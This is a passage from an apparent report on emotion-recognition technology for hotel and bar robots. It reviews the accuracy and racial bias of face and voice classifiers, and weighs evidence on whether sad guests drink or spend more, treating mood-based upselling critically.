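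The four tests apply to a voice as much as to a face. Arousal by itself doesn't identify an emotion. People also automatically speak up over noise, so a microphone in a busy bar may pick up signs of high arousal from everyone in it. Guests speaking a second language often talk slowly, whatever their mood. The robot has no record of how any of these guests normally talks.

### In a bar or a lobby

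Guests at a bar know that others can see them and, like the judo winners, smile mostly when they have somebody to smile at. In one experiment, people smiled during both a delightful task and a frustrating one. In another, pre-school children received a disappointing present, such as broken sunglasses, from an adult they did not know. They smiled and said thank you, but looked at the floor with their shoulders slumped. An adult who receives the wrong cocktail from a robot may well behave the same way, particularly if there is a queue behind them. If the classifier scores the smile as happiness, the robot will record the wrong cocktail as a success.

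Other guests show expressions that have nothing to do with the robot or the hotel. A man squinting at a menu lowers his brow, and a tired traveller's face is slack. Alcohol slurs speech, flushes some people's skin and makes some drinkers louder, and a robot could easily mistake any of these for emotion. Software is unlikely to learn the difference if its training videos show only sober people.

Culture affects which facial movements people make and how strongly they make them. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the West even when they represented similar experiences. A robot that applies one intensity cut-off to everyone could therefore detect fewer unhappy guests in one group than in another, even if both are equally unhappy. People in Europe and the United States quickly raise their eyebrows to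 greet a friend. In Samoa the movement means "yes", and Japanese adults consider it an impolite greeting. It is also part of the faces predicted for surprise and fear, so a robot could label a greeting as alarm.

Feelings are perhaps hardest to read from a face during conversation. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* describes an experiment in which speakers on video calls reported feeling joy, anger or sadness, as the researchers intended. Their measured facial expressions of anger and sadness did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Expressions of joy did differ, but angry speakers showed about as much joy on their faces as joyful speakers. A guest telling friends about a terrible taxi ride may scowl and shout while enjoying herself. Software that analysed only her face would miss her enjoyment, though software that also analysed what she was saying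 might detect it.

### Microsoft's withdrawal and the services that remain

For some years Microsoft sold developers a service that inferred emotions from photographs of faces. Its website, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Microsoft closed emotion inference to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it.

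Microsoft cited privacy, the lack of agreement on what "emotions" are, and the inability to generalise the link between expression and emotional state across uses, regions and demographic groups. It also warned that such labels could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. The concern about generalising matches the third of Barrett's tests, which is especially hard to meet in a hotel with international guests.

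Microsoft also retired the detection of smiles, gender, age, hair, facial hair and makeup, which went further than the psychology required. A smile, for example, is a visible movement that software can report without any theory of emotion. Microsoft kept face detection on general sale and planned to go on using the retired features in accessibility products such as Seeing AI, its app for people with impaired vision. A blind person who learns that a friend is smiling can combine that with what else they know about the friend, while a robot may act on the label alone. Microsoft also committed to examining every AI system that claims to infer emotional states, whether from faces or by other means, according to Sixteen:Nine's *Microsoft’s Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements*.

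Microsoft's largest rivals did not follow. In 2025 Amazon's Rekognition service still labelled faces with emotions such as happy, sad and angry, and Google's Cloud Vision still rated how likely a face was to show joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. In its documentation, Amazon warned developers that the labels describe a face's appearance and do not determine the person's internal emotional state. That is a fair statement of the science, but guests at a cocktail kiosk do not see it when they are offered a drink that supposedly matches their feelings.

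## How often the readings are right

Amazon warns that its labels describe how a face looks. The same caution applies to most of the accuracy figures in this field, because researchers usually test emotion software by comparing its readings with observers' labels. A few studies have instead asked the people on camera how they felt, and the software did much worse in those.

### Faces marked by observers

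Developers mostly test face software on large collections of photographs from the internet. In two of the most popular collections, AffectNet and RAF-DB, annotators gave each face a label such as happy, sad or angry. In a comparison of recent systems by Georgiou and colleagues, the best matched the annotators' label for about 92% of RAF-DB photographs and 65% to 68% of AffectNet photographs. Random guessing among seven labels would match about 14%.

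S2D, a research system from 2024, scored about 92% on the photograph collection RAF-DB and 68% on another, AffectNet, so a supplier that built it into a robot could truthfully advertise either number. Its accuracy on RAF-DB fell from 92.21% to 76.16% when it was trained on AffectNet instead of RAF-DB. A camera in a hotel bar would also supply pictures unlike those in the training set, so 76.16% is the better guide to accuracy there, though it is probably still too high.

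Scores on AffectNet are low partly because its annotators often disagreed. Two annotators labelling the same image chose the same label only 60.7% of the time. Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026), in *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, blame the practice of giving each face a single emotion, which they compare to making someone call a cyan object either green or blue. They also found that many AffectNet labels contradict the valence and arousal scores for the same picture. The 68% and the 60.7% may not come from comparable images. But if software matches the annotators more often than they match each other, it has probably learned their labelling habits, and a few more points of accuracy would be little evidence that it reads a guest's emotions better.

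Many of the photographs are also posed. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined about 380 random images from each collection and judged 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample to be posed. They counted a picture as posed if it showed a recognisable actor, a plain single-colour background, a smile without raised cheeks, or a direct look at the camera in studio-like light. The smile criterion probably makes the count too high, since few of the winning judo fighters raised their cheeks either. Even so, a large share of the test faces show people trying to look happy or angry, and software labels such faces more accurately than a spontaneous expression like that of a tired guest at a hotel bar.

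### Faces marked by the people themselves

*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) tested emotion recognition with a Sanbot Elf, a humanoid robot close to a service robot. In a laboratory, twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two unscripted conversations of about five minutes with the robot, in which a language model tried to evoke a particular emotion. Afterwards they reported what they had felt. The researchers compared these 40 reports with labels from a face classifier and with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4, which analysed what the people had said.

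The face classifier output disgust 14 times and anger 11 times, although only one person reported disgust. In five of the eight conversations where people said they had felt attentive, the classifier output disgust. When people reported an emotion that the classifier could output, it was right 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The published counts imply that it was right in 5 of 21 such cases. Random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time, so the experiment gives little reason to think the face labels were better than chance.

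Dragut and colleagues attribute the errors to the "poker face" people have when they concentrate on talking to a machine. The classifier scores their lowered brow and still mouth as hostility. The laboratory may have made people more serious than they would be elsewhere, but guests also concentrate when they try to make a robot understand an order in a crowded bar.

GPT-4's analysis of the words matched 45% of the reports, and it had more possible labels to choose from. It detected happiness in 12 of 14 cases, but calmness in only 2 of 9 and attention in 1 of 8. A program that output "happiness" every time would have scored 35%, partly because the robot was aiming for happiness in all of the second conversations. GPT-4 also confused the emotion in a story with the emotion of the person telling it. If someone described a past fright that had ended well, it tended to label them as frightened.

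The participants didn't seem to notice. They rated the robot's understanding of their emotions at 3.6 out of 5 after the first conversation and 4.0 after the second.

van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, looked for fear and discomfort, which a hotel would also want to detect. They put 32 people in a moving simulator of a self-driving car, which in some runs had to stop for a pedestrian. The participants turned a knob between 0 and 10 to show how comfortable they were, and the knob readings fell during cornering and braking. The researchers could analyse 24 of the faces. Fifteen showed no detectable reaction to the critical event. Among the other nine, eight showed a happy expression and four showed surprise, and fear was never the dominant expression.

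The software may have labelled the smiles correctly, since people can smile from relief or embarrassment after a scare. In an earlier simulator study that van Elburg and colleagues summarise, software labelled 94.3% of 31,180 images neutral and none fearful. Van Elburg and colleagues predicted discomfort more successfully from the car's motion and the electrical conductance of the skin, but measuring skin conductance requires electrodes, which hotel guests don't wear.

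Both experiments were small. Each tested particular software, so other software might have done better, though not on the 15 passengers if their faces really did not move.

### Voices in natural speech

Researchers tested voice software on short podcast clips of spontaneous speech in a challenge at Interspeech 2025, a speech technology conference. *MATER* (2025), which describes one of the entries, reports a test set of 3,200 clips, divided equally among anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral speech. At least five listeners label each clip in the podcast collection, according to *SHALA-LLM* (2026). The listeners label the emotion they perceive, and the speakers do not say how they felt.

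The challenge ranked entries by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the emotions, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For sadness, precision is the share of the software's "sad" labels that are right, and recall is the share of sad clips that it labels sad. If 40 clips are sad, and the software labels 50 clips sad and gets 20 of them right, its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 for sadness is 0.44.

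Macro-F1 prevents software from scoring well by ignoring rare emotions. In one version of the podcast collection, 52,753 of 116,074 clips are neutral and only 1,997 are fearful, according to *Prompt Amplification and Zero-Shot Late Fusion in Audio-Language Models* (2026). A program that always output "neutral" would be right 45% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 0.08.

The winning system, described in *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), combines 14 models, most of which analyse both the sound of the voice and a transcript of the words. It chose the same label as the listeners for 43.19% of the clips, with a macro-F1 of 0.4316. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 12.5%.

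The challenge organisers also left out clips on which the listeners could not agree. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues counted about 20,000 clips without a consensus in the data they trained on. A robot in a bar cannot skip customers whose tone is ambiguous, so its accuracy would probably be lower than the challenge results suggest, even if it were measured against the judgements of the same kind of listener.

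Entrants in a second part of the challenge predicted valence and arousal on scales from 1 to 7. They were scored by the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predictions match the listeners' ratings exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tzeng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learnt*, had the best result for valence, 0.6953, but most of that score comes from separating pleasant clips from unpleasant ones. When they looked only at the most unpleasant clips, which listeners had rated between 1 and 3, the coefficient was 0.055. Some of this drop is inevitable because ratings vary less within a narrow band. Still, the system would be of very little use to a hotel that wanted to know which of two unhappy callers was angrier.

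### General audio models

Audio language models are general models that accept a recording and a question in ordinary words. In *Audio System One Model*, Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026) tested six downloadable models, without training them for the task, on 3,113 podcast clips and the same eight emotions as the challenge. Their macro-F1 ranged from 0.16 to 0.31. Extra training on 169,000 labelled clips raised one model's score from 0.26 to 0.36. The best specialised systems, including one the researchers built, reached about 0.40.

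The general models depended mostly on the words. The best of the six kept 84% of its score when given only a transcript. On 17 collections in which the transcript gave no clue to the emotion, mostly because actors had spoken the same sentences in different moods, the best general model scored 0.28 and the researchers' own system 0.42. A general model would probably label a guest who says "that's fine" in an icy voice as content.

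Bellver-Soler and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were reliable, using a score that penalises confident mistakes. All six models did worse than a fixed answer that ignored the recording and gave each emotion its usual frequency. A confidence threshold would therefore do little to screen out wrong readings. When the researchers replaced the emotions' names and descriptions with synonyms and paraphrases, one model's score fell from 0.29 to 0.21.

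These results do not cover the leading commercial models. *EmoS* (2026) tests two of them on emotional intelligence in speech, a wider measure that covers perceiving, understanding, using and managing emotions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio averaged 54.1 out of 100 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.6, compared with 84.8 for people and 26.4 for random answers. Both companies have since released newer models, which may well do much better.

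### Noise, distance and light

Podcast speakers sit close to a good microphone, whereas a customer at a bar may stand a metre from the robot while music plays and other people talk. In *Multi-Channel Speech Enhancement for Cocktail Party Speech Emotion Recognition*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated these conditions by adding noise, echo and overlapping voices to existing recordings, because they knew of no public collection of real cocktail-party speech with emotion labels.

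The test started with recordings of acted conversations and four emotions, so guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.25. Unprocessed sound from one microphone gave 0.53. Software that cleaned up the sound from a single microphone raised the score to about 0.58, and a microphone array with software to separate the voices and remove echo raised it to 0.66. Without the separation step, the array's score fell to 0.57, and without the echo step it fell only to 0.64. A cheap kiosk may not have microphone arrays, as BRILLO does.

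Scores were much lower on clips from video-sharing websites, where people were not acting. The score for voice alone was 0.36, even with the array processing. This is probably closer to how a robot would score in a bar, though the noise in this test was also artificial.

*MAJIC* (2026) reports much higher scores, with an F1 of 86% in restaurant noise and 85% with rock music. But the speaker has to wear the system's sensors, so these figures don't show how accurate a robot on the other side of a counter would be.

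Georgiou and colleagues list uneven lighting, turned heads, blur, low resolution, and hands or glasses in front of the face as common causes of error in face software. A dim bar can have all of these at once, and customers repeatedly cover part of their faces when they drink. The internet photographs used in the benchmarks have some of the same problems, so the scores already reflect part of their effect.

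### Differences between groups of guests

An average score can hide a system that works well for some guests and badly for others. Khan and Stinson tested two research models, one that had learned from RAF-DB and one from AffectNet, on FairFace, a set of photographs with a balanced mix of races as judged by observers. They selected faces that the models had labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, and counted how many were actually smiling or neutral:

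| Race as judged by observers | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

All the differences from white faces were statistically significant except the one for smiling Latino faces. Middle Eastern faces had a significantly higher share of neutral expressions, 51.4%, but not of smiles.

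The table's percentages are shares of the negative labels, not the chance that a smiling Black guest will get one, so they would also rise for any group whose photographs contained fewer real frowns. But a large difference in the number of frowns seems unlikely to explain every row. Khan and Stinson suspect the training photographs, and only 4% of those they sampled showed people with the darkest skin. They also note that people judge the expressions of other races more negatively, and software that learns from people's labels can pick up the same bias. A hotel robot could therefore treat contented guests of some races as unhappy or hostile more often than those of other races.

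Lauren Rhue audited commercial emotion software in 2018 with a small set of photographs and only two race labels. Her results are too old to be a good guide to what a hotel can buy now, because suppliers have had eight years to retrain or withdraw their products, and Microsoft has stopped selling emotion inference. *Gender Shades*, another well-known audit from 2018, found that commercial software was worst at classifying the gender of darker-skinned women, but it did not test emotion labels. Khan and Stinson's newer work covers seven groups, but they tested research models. A hotelier cannot assume that a commercial product has the same bias, or that it has none.

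There is less evidence on other differences between people. Georgiou and colleagues list age, gender and culture among the reasons the same emotion looks different on different faces. Dragut and colleagues recruited people aged 22 to 90 but published one accuracy figure for everybody. They also excluded people with known cognitive impairments or neurological disorders, so their results may not hold for a guest with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face. Georgiou and colleagues describe research systems designed for autistic people and for people with facial-nerve paralysis, whose expressions a general classifier could easily misread. Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested speech in 13 languages but published averages across collections, so a hotel could not learn from them how well the software works for its Korean or Brazilian guests.

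### Whether combining signals helps

Robots such as BRILLO combine the face, the voice and the words. Ferreira, Gris and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features*, measured what the words add in their entry for the Interspeech challenge, and other researchers have made similar comparisons:

| Test | Signals | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
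| Ferreira and colleagues, podcasts, eight emotions | Voice | 0.366 |
| | Voice and words | 0.401 |
| Bellver-Soler and colleagues, podcasts, eight emotions | Voice | 0.383 |
| | Voice and words | 0.402 |
| Chen and colleagues, acted speech with simulated noise, four emotions | Voice | 0.659 |
| | Voice and face | 0.792 |
| Chen and colleagues, web videos with simulated noise | Voice | 0.363 |
| | Voice and face | 0.623 |

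Analyzing a speaker's words as well as their voice improves accuracy slightly when the recording is clear. Tzeng and colleagues note that the words matter more for valence and the voice for arousal. Adding the face helps a great deal when the recording is noisy, partly because noise doesn't affect the image. Chen and colleagues simulated problems only with the sound, but loud bars are often dark too, so the gain there could be smaller.

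All four comparisons used labels from observers. People who listened to a podcast clip heard both the voice and the words, so software that also has both is bound to come closer to their opinion, but it may not come closer to what the speaker felt. In the one experiment above that compared two signals with people's own reports, readings from the words were more accurate than readings from the face, and Dragut and colleagues advise designers to give the words more weight. A robot that gave the two equal weight could have turned some of GPT-4's correct readings into wrong ones.

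### Accuracy in working venues

None of these studies took place in a working hotel, bar or restaurant. The BRILLO team tried its robot on a crowd at a technology fair, but counted misunderstood orders and did not check the mood labels. The nearest equivalent is the Sanbot experiment, with 40 conversations in a laboratory where the researchers kept noise and distractions to a minimum. Its participants were volunteers who had agreed to talk to a robot, and they were not drinking, queuing or complaining about a room.

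## Choosing what the robot does with a detected mood

Without accuracy figures from working venues, a designer has to expect many wrong readings. How much harm they do depends on what the robot does next. A guest wrongly labelled sad probably won't notice if the robot lowers its voice, but if it persuades her to order a double whisky, she may regret it.

### Six responses and what they assume

The table lists six things a robot could do for a guest the software labelled unhappy, roughly from mildest to strongest. The gains and losses are invented and include only effects on the guest.

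| Response | What it assumes about the guest | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak more quietly and skip the jokes | She would like a calmer manner | 1 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Ask a question, such as how her journey was | She is willing to talk to a machine | 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Fetch a member of staff | She wants a person's attention | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Offer comfort | She wants a machine to mention her feelings, perhaps in front of others | 3 | 5 | 0.63 |
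| Suggest a drink to suit the mood | Her mood affects what she would enjoy, and the designer knows how | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Suggest a stronger or dearer drink | More alcohol or more spending will do her good | 1 | 9 | 0.90 |

The break-even probability is how likely the assumption must be before the response does more good than harm on average. It equals the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so for fetching a member of staff it is 2 ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.25. Another designer would choose different numbers, but it is hard to think of reasonable ones that would make serving a stronger drink a safe response to an uncertain reading.

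In the earlier hotel lobby example, a scowling guest had a 0.21 chance of being angry. By the table's numbers, that justifies only speaking more quietly or asking a question. If contented guests rarely scowled, the chance would be 0.57, and the robot could also fetch somebody or suggest a drink.

The number to compare with the last column is the chance that the guest has the feeling and also wants the response, not the classifier's score. Suppose a guest labelled sad has a 0.6 chance of being sad, and half of all sad guests would like the robot to mention it. The chance that she would welcome comfort is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, less than half the minimum in the table.

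The results also change if the designer counts the bar's profit, since a more expensive drink earns the bar more whatever the guest's mood. If the designer adds 4 to both outcomes, the gain rises to 5, the loss falls to 5, and the break-even probability drops from 0.90 to 0.50. If the designer adds 9, a wrong guess carries no loss, and the calculation favours offering the more expensive drink to everybody. An operator who wants to know whose interests a robot serves could therefore ask the supplier for the values assigned to each outcome.

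### Asking a question and fetching a person

Asking a question also lets the guest's answer correct the robot's reading of their mood. In the experiment with the Sanbot robot, a language model that analysed people's words matched their own reports of how they felt more often than the face classifier did. Asking also doesn't require a detector. A robot could ask every guest about the journey, as many receptionists do. A detector would only help it choose whom to ask when there is a queue.

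Fetching a member of staff replaces the robot's judgement with a person's. This works only if someone is free to come and staff keep responding after several false alarms. In the lobby example, staff would answer 24 calls in an evening and find an angry guest on five of them.

A robot can also discourage staff from approaching customers. In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put a small talking robot, which did not read moods, at the entrance of a Japanese bedding shop. Over 12 days they compared the shop without the robot, with it, and with it on a display stand beside a sample pillow. The share of passers-by who stopped rose from 0.73% without the robot to 1.50% with it and 2.48% with it on the stand. Staff approached 19.73%, 13.41% and 4.83% of those who stopped, respectively.

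The percentage fell partly because many more people stopped. The published percentages imply that staff approached about 29 people without the robot, 44 with it and 24 with the stand. But the number who came into the shop straight after staff approached them also fell, from about 13 without the robot to 5 with it and 4 with the stand. Staff told the researchers that they did not like to interrupt a customer who was talking to the robot, and that pauses in its speech made it hard to tell when the conversation was over. In addition, many of the people who stopped were children.

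The same thing could easily happen at a hotel desk, where a receptionist may leave an unhappy guest alone because the guest seems busy with the robot. Song, Okafuji and colleagues recommend simple, explicit handovers. A robot could tell the guest that a staff member is coming and show the staff member what the guest has asked for. It doesn't need to pass on the mood label, which the staff member might trust too much.

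### An extra shot for the tired

The Robo-Barista is the clearest example of a robot that acted on a detected state over several weeks. It was a Furhat, a robot head with an animated face, connected to a coffee machine. Lim, Robb and colleagues installed it for six weeks in a common room for staff and postgraduates at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh (*Feeding the Coffee Habit*, 2023).

When a customer scanned a loyalty card, the robot suggested the drink they had ordered most often. Once they had confirmed the order, it offered to "detect if you need a stronger coffee". If they agreed, Cisco software built on Google's and Microsoft's image services estimated tiredness from their face, and the robot suggested an extra shot if the estimate was high. The robot made small talk while the drink was brewing, then asked the customer to rate their satisfaction out of 10 and say whether it had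 served the right drink.

Lim and colleagues recorded 186 interactions. Of the 53 people who signed up, 21 completed the first and last questionnaires. Satisfaction averaged 7.25 in the 112 interactions that the team could analyse in detail. Seven factors together explained about a third of the variation in the ratings, and the most influential was whether the robot had served the right drink. The tiredness detector was not one of the seven, so the study does not show whether its suggestions made anyone more satisfied.

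Three of the 21 commented on the detector that Lim and colleagues describe. One loved the suggestion of extra caffeine and found it "quite funny". Another complained that the robot suggested an extra dose every time and asked, "do i constantly look tired?" The third suspected that the detector was random.

Lim and colleagues do not report the detector's accuracy, how many customers agreed to use it, or how often it suggested an extra shot. Without those figures, nobody can tell which of the three was closest to the truth. The software might detect tiredness at every visit because a customer has heavy eyelids, or because the customer is a postgraduate student who really is tired every day. The researchers could easily have checked, because the robot already asked for a rating out of 10 after each drink and could also have asked customers to rate their tiredness.

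The robot could also have skipped the detector. Instead of asking the customer for permission to judge whether she needed a stronger coffee, it could have asked whether she wanted one. She knows how tired she is, and she also knows whether she plans to sleep in two hours, which no camera can see. The detector adds something only if people are poor judges of how much caffeine they need, or if they enjoy having the robot guess.

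Some customers probably enjoyed it, at least at first. But six of the 21 customers wanted less repetition from one visit to the next, and one wanted a way to make the robot "shut up". Asking permission at every visit adds to the repetition, although a robot could store a refusal.

The Robo-Barista's setting was also low-stakes in other ways. The coffee was free, so nobody made money from an extra shot, and the 21 customers were colleagues who had volunteered. Eighteen described the robot as a tool for performing tasks, and five mentioned free coffee as a reason to use it. A paying hotel guest may be less amused when a robot tells her she looks exhausted.

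A similar detector may also be harder to build now that Microsoft has retired much of its face analysis, although Lim and colleagues do not say which measurements theirs needed.

### Comfort and being misread

The case for robots that offer comfort is that an unhappy guest may have nobody else to talk to at one in the morning, and some people find it easier to complain to a machine than to a person. Most of the evidence from hotels, however, is about how guests react when the robot itself has failed them.

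Customers are less likely to accept an apology for a service failure from a robot than from a human employee, according to a 2021 study by Hu and colleagues summarised in *Robots vs Humans* (Chan, 2025). Putting things right usually requires attention to one person's circumstances, and customers doubt that robots can give it. Their doubt seems reasonable, because a robot's apology for a filthy room doesn't solve the guest's problem if the robot can't offer another room.

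Durham University describes an analysis of 9,707 online reviews of 412 hotels in eight countries. Joy was the most common emotion in guests' accounts of robots, and guests expressed discontent mainly when a robot malfunctioned. If a robot detects that a guest is annoyed, the robot itself is therefore quite likely to be the cause. Calling someone to fix the problem would do more good than sympathising.

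A humanlike robot may also lead guests to expect more than it can do. For *Konnichiwa, Mr. Robot*, Leung (2022) spent two evenings in May 2018 watching 24 visitors in the lobby of a Henn-na Hotel in Tokyo, where lifelike robot receptionists played recorded messages and could not understand speech. More than half of the visitors complimented the robots when they first saw them, but guests were disappointed by how little the robots could interact. The sample was small, and robots can now hold a conversation. But guests are likely to reply to a sympathetic remark, so a robot that offers one should be able to respond to what the guest says next.

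In *Emotional Intelligence and Anthropomorphic Design in Service Robots*, Abukhalifeh (2026) surveyed 319 hotel guests in Hangzhou, China. Guests who perceived a robot as more emotionally intelligent and more humanlike reported more positive emotions, and through those emotions they rated the service more highly. Their worries about the robot failing did not change this pattern.

This evidence concerns guests' impressions of robots and does not show that any of the robots could recognise an emotion. Guests might also credit the robot with more emotional intelligence because they enjoyed their stay. In the Sanbot experiment, people rated the robot's understanding highly although its face readings were poor. A robot with a friendly script and no camera could do well in the Hangzhou survey. To find out what emotion recognition adds, researchers would have to compare two identical robots, one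 using real readings and the other random ones, without telling guests which was which.

People are probably slower to notice a misreading that the robot doesn't mention. The Robo-Barista's customers could object because the suggestion of an extra shot revealed the label. If a robot labels a guest hostile without telling her, she may notice only that it is rather curt. If it names the feeling, she can correct it, but she may also be embarrassed or offended, particularly if the label is "angry" and her friends are listening. The three comments from Edinburgh are too few to show how often this would happen, and they concern tiredness, which most people don't mind admitting.

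A designer can avoid most of this problem by having the robot propose an action without mentioning the feeling. "Would you like a quieter table?" works whether the guest is sad, tired or merely talking on the phone, and she can decline without having to deny anything about her state of mind.

### Do sad people want a drink?

A robot that offers a sad guest a drink to cheer them up relies on the common belief that people drink more when they feel low. Psychologists have long built theories on the same idea. Dora, Piccirillo and colleagues (2023), in *The daily association between affect and alcohol use*, tested it by pooling the original data from 69 studies that recorded people's daily moods and drinking, covering 12,394 people and 353,762 days. Participants drank on 31.7% of days and had an average of 4.69 drinks on those days.

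The researchers compared each person's days with that person's own average, so a gloomy person's ordinary day did not count as a bad one. Their model estimated the effect of a mood one standard deviation above that average, which is a clearly noticeable change for most people:

| Compared with the person's usual day | Chance of drinking at all | Drinks on a drinking day |
|---|---|---|
| More negative mood | 5% to 10% lower | 0 to 0.02 fewer |
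| More positive mood | 16% to 28% higher | 0.04 to 0.07 more |

Dora and colleagues found that people were not more likely to drink on bad days. If anything, they were slightly less likely, but the researchers had decided in advance that a change this small would not matter in practice. The result was similar for light and heavy drinkers, and for people who said they drank to cope. Of the 38 co-authors who answered an internal survey, 20 had expected bad moods to go with drinking.

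On good days, people were also 17% to 23% more likely to binge, which the researchers defined as at least four drinks for women and five for men. People may be in a good mood because they are looking forward to a night out, so happiness isn't necessarily the cause of the drinking.

Other research partly disagrees. In laboratory experiments, people have repeatedly drunk more after researchers changed their mood, including for the worse. *Towards an affect intensity regulation hypothesis*, another meta-analysis, found that people drank more on days with stronger moods of either kind. It used published averages from about 38 studies, whereas Dora and colleagues had the raw data and could analyse it all in the same way. The title of a 2022 review, *Positive but not negative affect is associated with increased daily drinking likelihood*, gives a result that agrees with Dora and colleagues' findings.

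The laboratory experiments may be more relevant to a bar than the diary studies. Many sad people stay at home, which lowers the amount of drinking on bad days in the diary studies. A guest at a hotel bar has already gone out, has alcohol in front of her, and may have nothing else to do that evening. The laboratory is similar in that the drink is free or easy to get and arrives just after the change of mood. Quite possibly, sad people drink no more than usual overall, but those who end up in a bar drink more.

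Dora and colleagues also warn that their participants were mostly young, Western and white, and that few were in treatment for alcohol problems. Scores above 70 out of 100 for negative mood made up less than 1% of the data, so the study offers little evidence about the worst days, when a bartender would most want to be careful.

None of these studies examined which drink suits which mood. Research on how much people drink does not support Mixmaster Moodie's matching of cocktails to seven emotions, though the matching may be good entertainment. Evidence from the venue, such as the ratings that BRILLO collects, would be a better basis for choosing drinks by mood.

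### Sadness and spending

There is better evidence that sadness makes people willing to pay more. Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (2004), in *Heart strings and purse strings*, made students sad with a film clip and let them choose between an object and various sums of money. Sad students gave up about 30% more money for the object than those in a neutral mood. Disgust lowered the price people would pay.

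A second experiment used participants' own money. In *Misery is not Miserly*, Cryder, Lerner and colleagues (2008) paid 33 people $10 each to take part. Some watched a film scene in which a boy's mentor dies and wrote about how such a loss would affect them. The others watched a clip about the Great Barrier Reef and wrote about their daily activities. Everyone could then buy an insulated water bottle. The sad group was willing to pay $2.11 on average, and the neutral group $0.56.

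The effect appeared only among people who were focused on themselves. Cryder and colleagues measured this self-focus by counting "I", "me", "my" and "myself" in the essays. They suggest that sad people who are thinking about themselves feel diminished and that buying something helps make up for it. A robot that asks a sad guest how she feels and then offers her a more expensive drink would come uncomfortably close to recreating the conditions of the experiment. The next section discusses whether such an offer is manipulation.

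The first result has held up in one replication, with a smaller effect than Cryder's. *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited* (Garg, Williams and Lerner, 2018) tested 111 students with a different sad film and a choice between a water bottle and cash. Sad students valued the bottle at $6.42 and the others at $5.35, a difference of 20%. Half of the students could eat buttered popcorn and have a drink during the film, which did not change the effect.

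Garg and colleagues combined their result with the 2004 one and estimated the effect at 0.43 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.77). If valuations follow bell curves, a randomly chosen sad person would value the object more than a randomly chosen neutral person about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if sadness had no effect. Lerner worked on all three studies, and Garg and colleagues call for much larger replications with more varied participants.

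A bar would gain less from such a robot than these figures suggest. The researchers knew which participants were sad because they had just shown them a sad film. If only one in five guests labelled sad were sad, a 20% increase in what sad guests would pay would average about 4% across everyone with the label. The robot might also confuse sadness with disgust, which seems to make people pay less. An accurate detector would be more profitable, but it would also pick out the guests least able to judge calmly what the drink was worth to them.

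### Robots that recommend and sell

Robots can increase sales without reading moods. Song, Baba and colleagues (2022), in *Service Robots in a Bakery Shop*, placed one small robot at the entrance of a bakery in Osaka and another inside, where it recommended six kinds of bread. Average spending per customer was about 18% higher than a year earlier on the eight days with robots and about 3% lower on the three days without them. The number of customers rose by about 16% on both sets of days, so the robots did not bring in more people.

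Human operators, one of them a voice actor, spoke through both robots and had instructions not to admit they were human. They could hear a customer's tone and adjust what they said, so the experiment shows what a skilled salesperson can do through a robot. The robots worked from Thursday to Sunday and were hidden from Monday to Wednesday. Comparing sales with the previous year's removes some of the difference between weekdays and weekends, but three days without the robots are a small sample.

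The most forceful tactic, telling customers to consider a particular bread and put it on their tray, was also the most effective. It was associated with more purchases, while describing the bread had no clear effect. A bar that wanted to raise its sales could have its robot press customers harder without knowing their moods.

The robot in the bedding shop, which used a language model to hold its own conversations, did not increase sales. Out of about 20,000 passers-by in each condition, 17 people bought something on the days without the robot, 18 with it and 13 when it was on the stand. The differences were not statistically significant, and with so few purchases the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

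Chan tested hotel upselling with online scenarios shown to 270 people in the United States. A human salesperson produced more satisfaction and a stronger intention to return than a robot when offering either an upgrade or an extra service alone. The robot was more competitive when it offered both together. The participants weren't at a hotel desk or paying for a room, so the results are a weak guide to what guests would spend.

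The shape of a robot may affect what people order. In a test with 118 people at a university cafeteria in Hong Kong, those who ordered through a robot without human features were more likely to choose a soft drink or an indulgent option than those who ordered through a humanoid, according to CUHK Business School's *How robot servers tempt unhealthy diets*. The researchers think being served by a machine can make people feel left out, so they comfort themselves with food. In one of the online experiments, the effect appeared among people who imagined eating alone but not for groups of four.

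Penn State's *Fries with that?* describes a similar result with voices. People who watched a video of ordering at a drive-through were more likely to choose a cheeseburger and fries over a steak salad if an AI took the order. The researchers attribute this to the mental effort of talking to a machine, and adding a humanlike avatar reduced it. Participants made their choices online after a one-minute video. The two teams explain their results differently.

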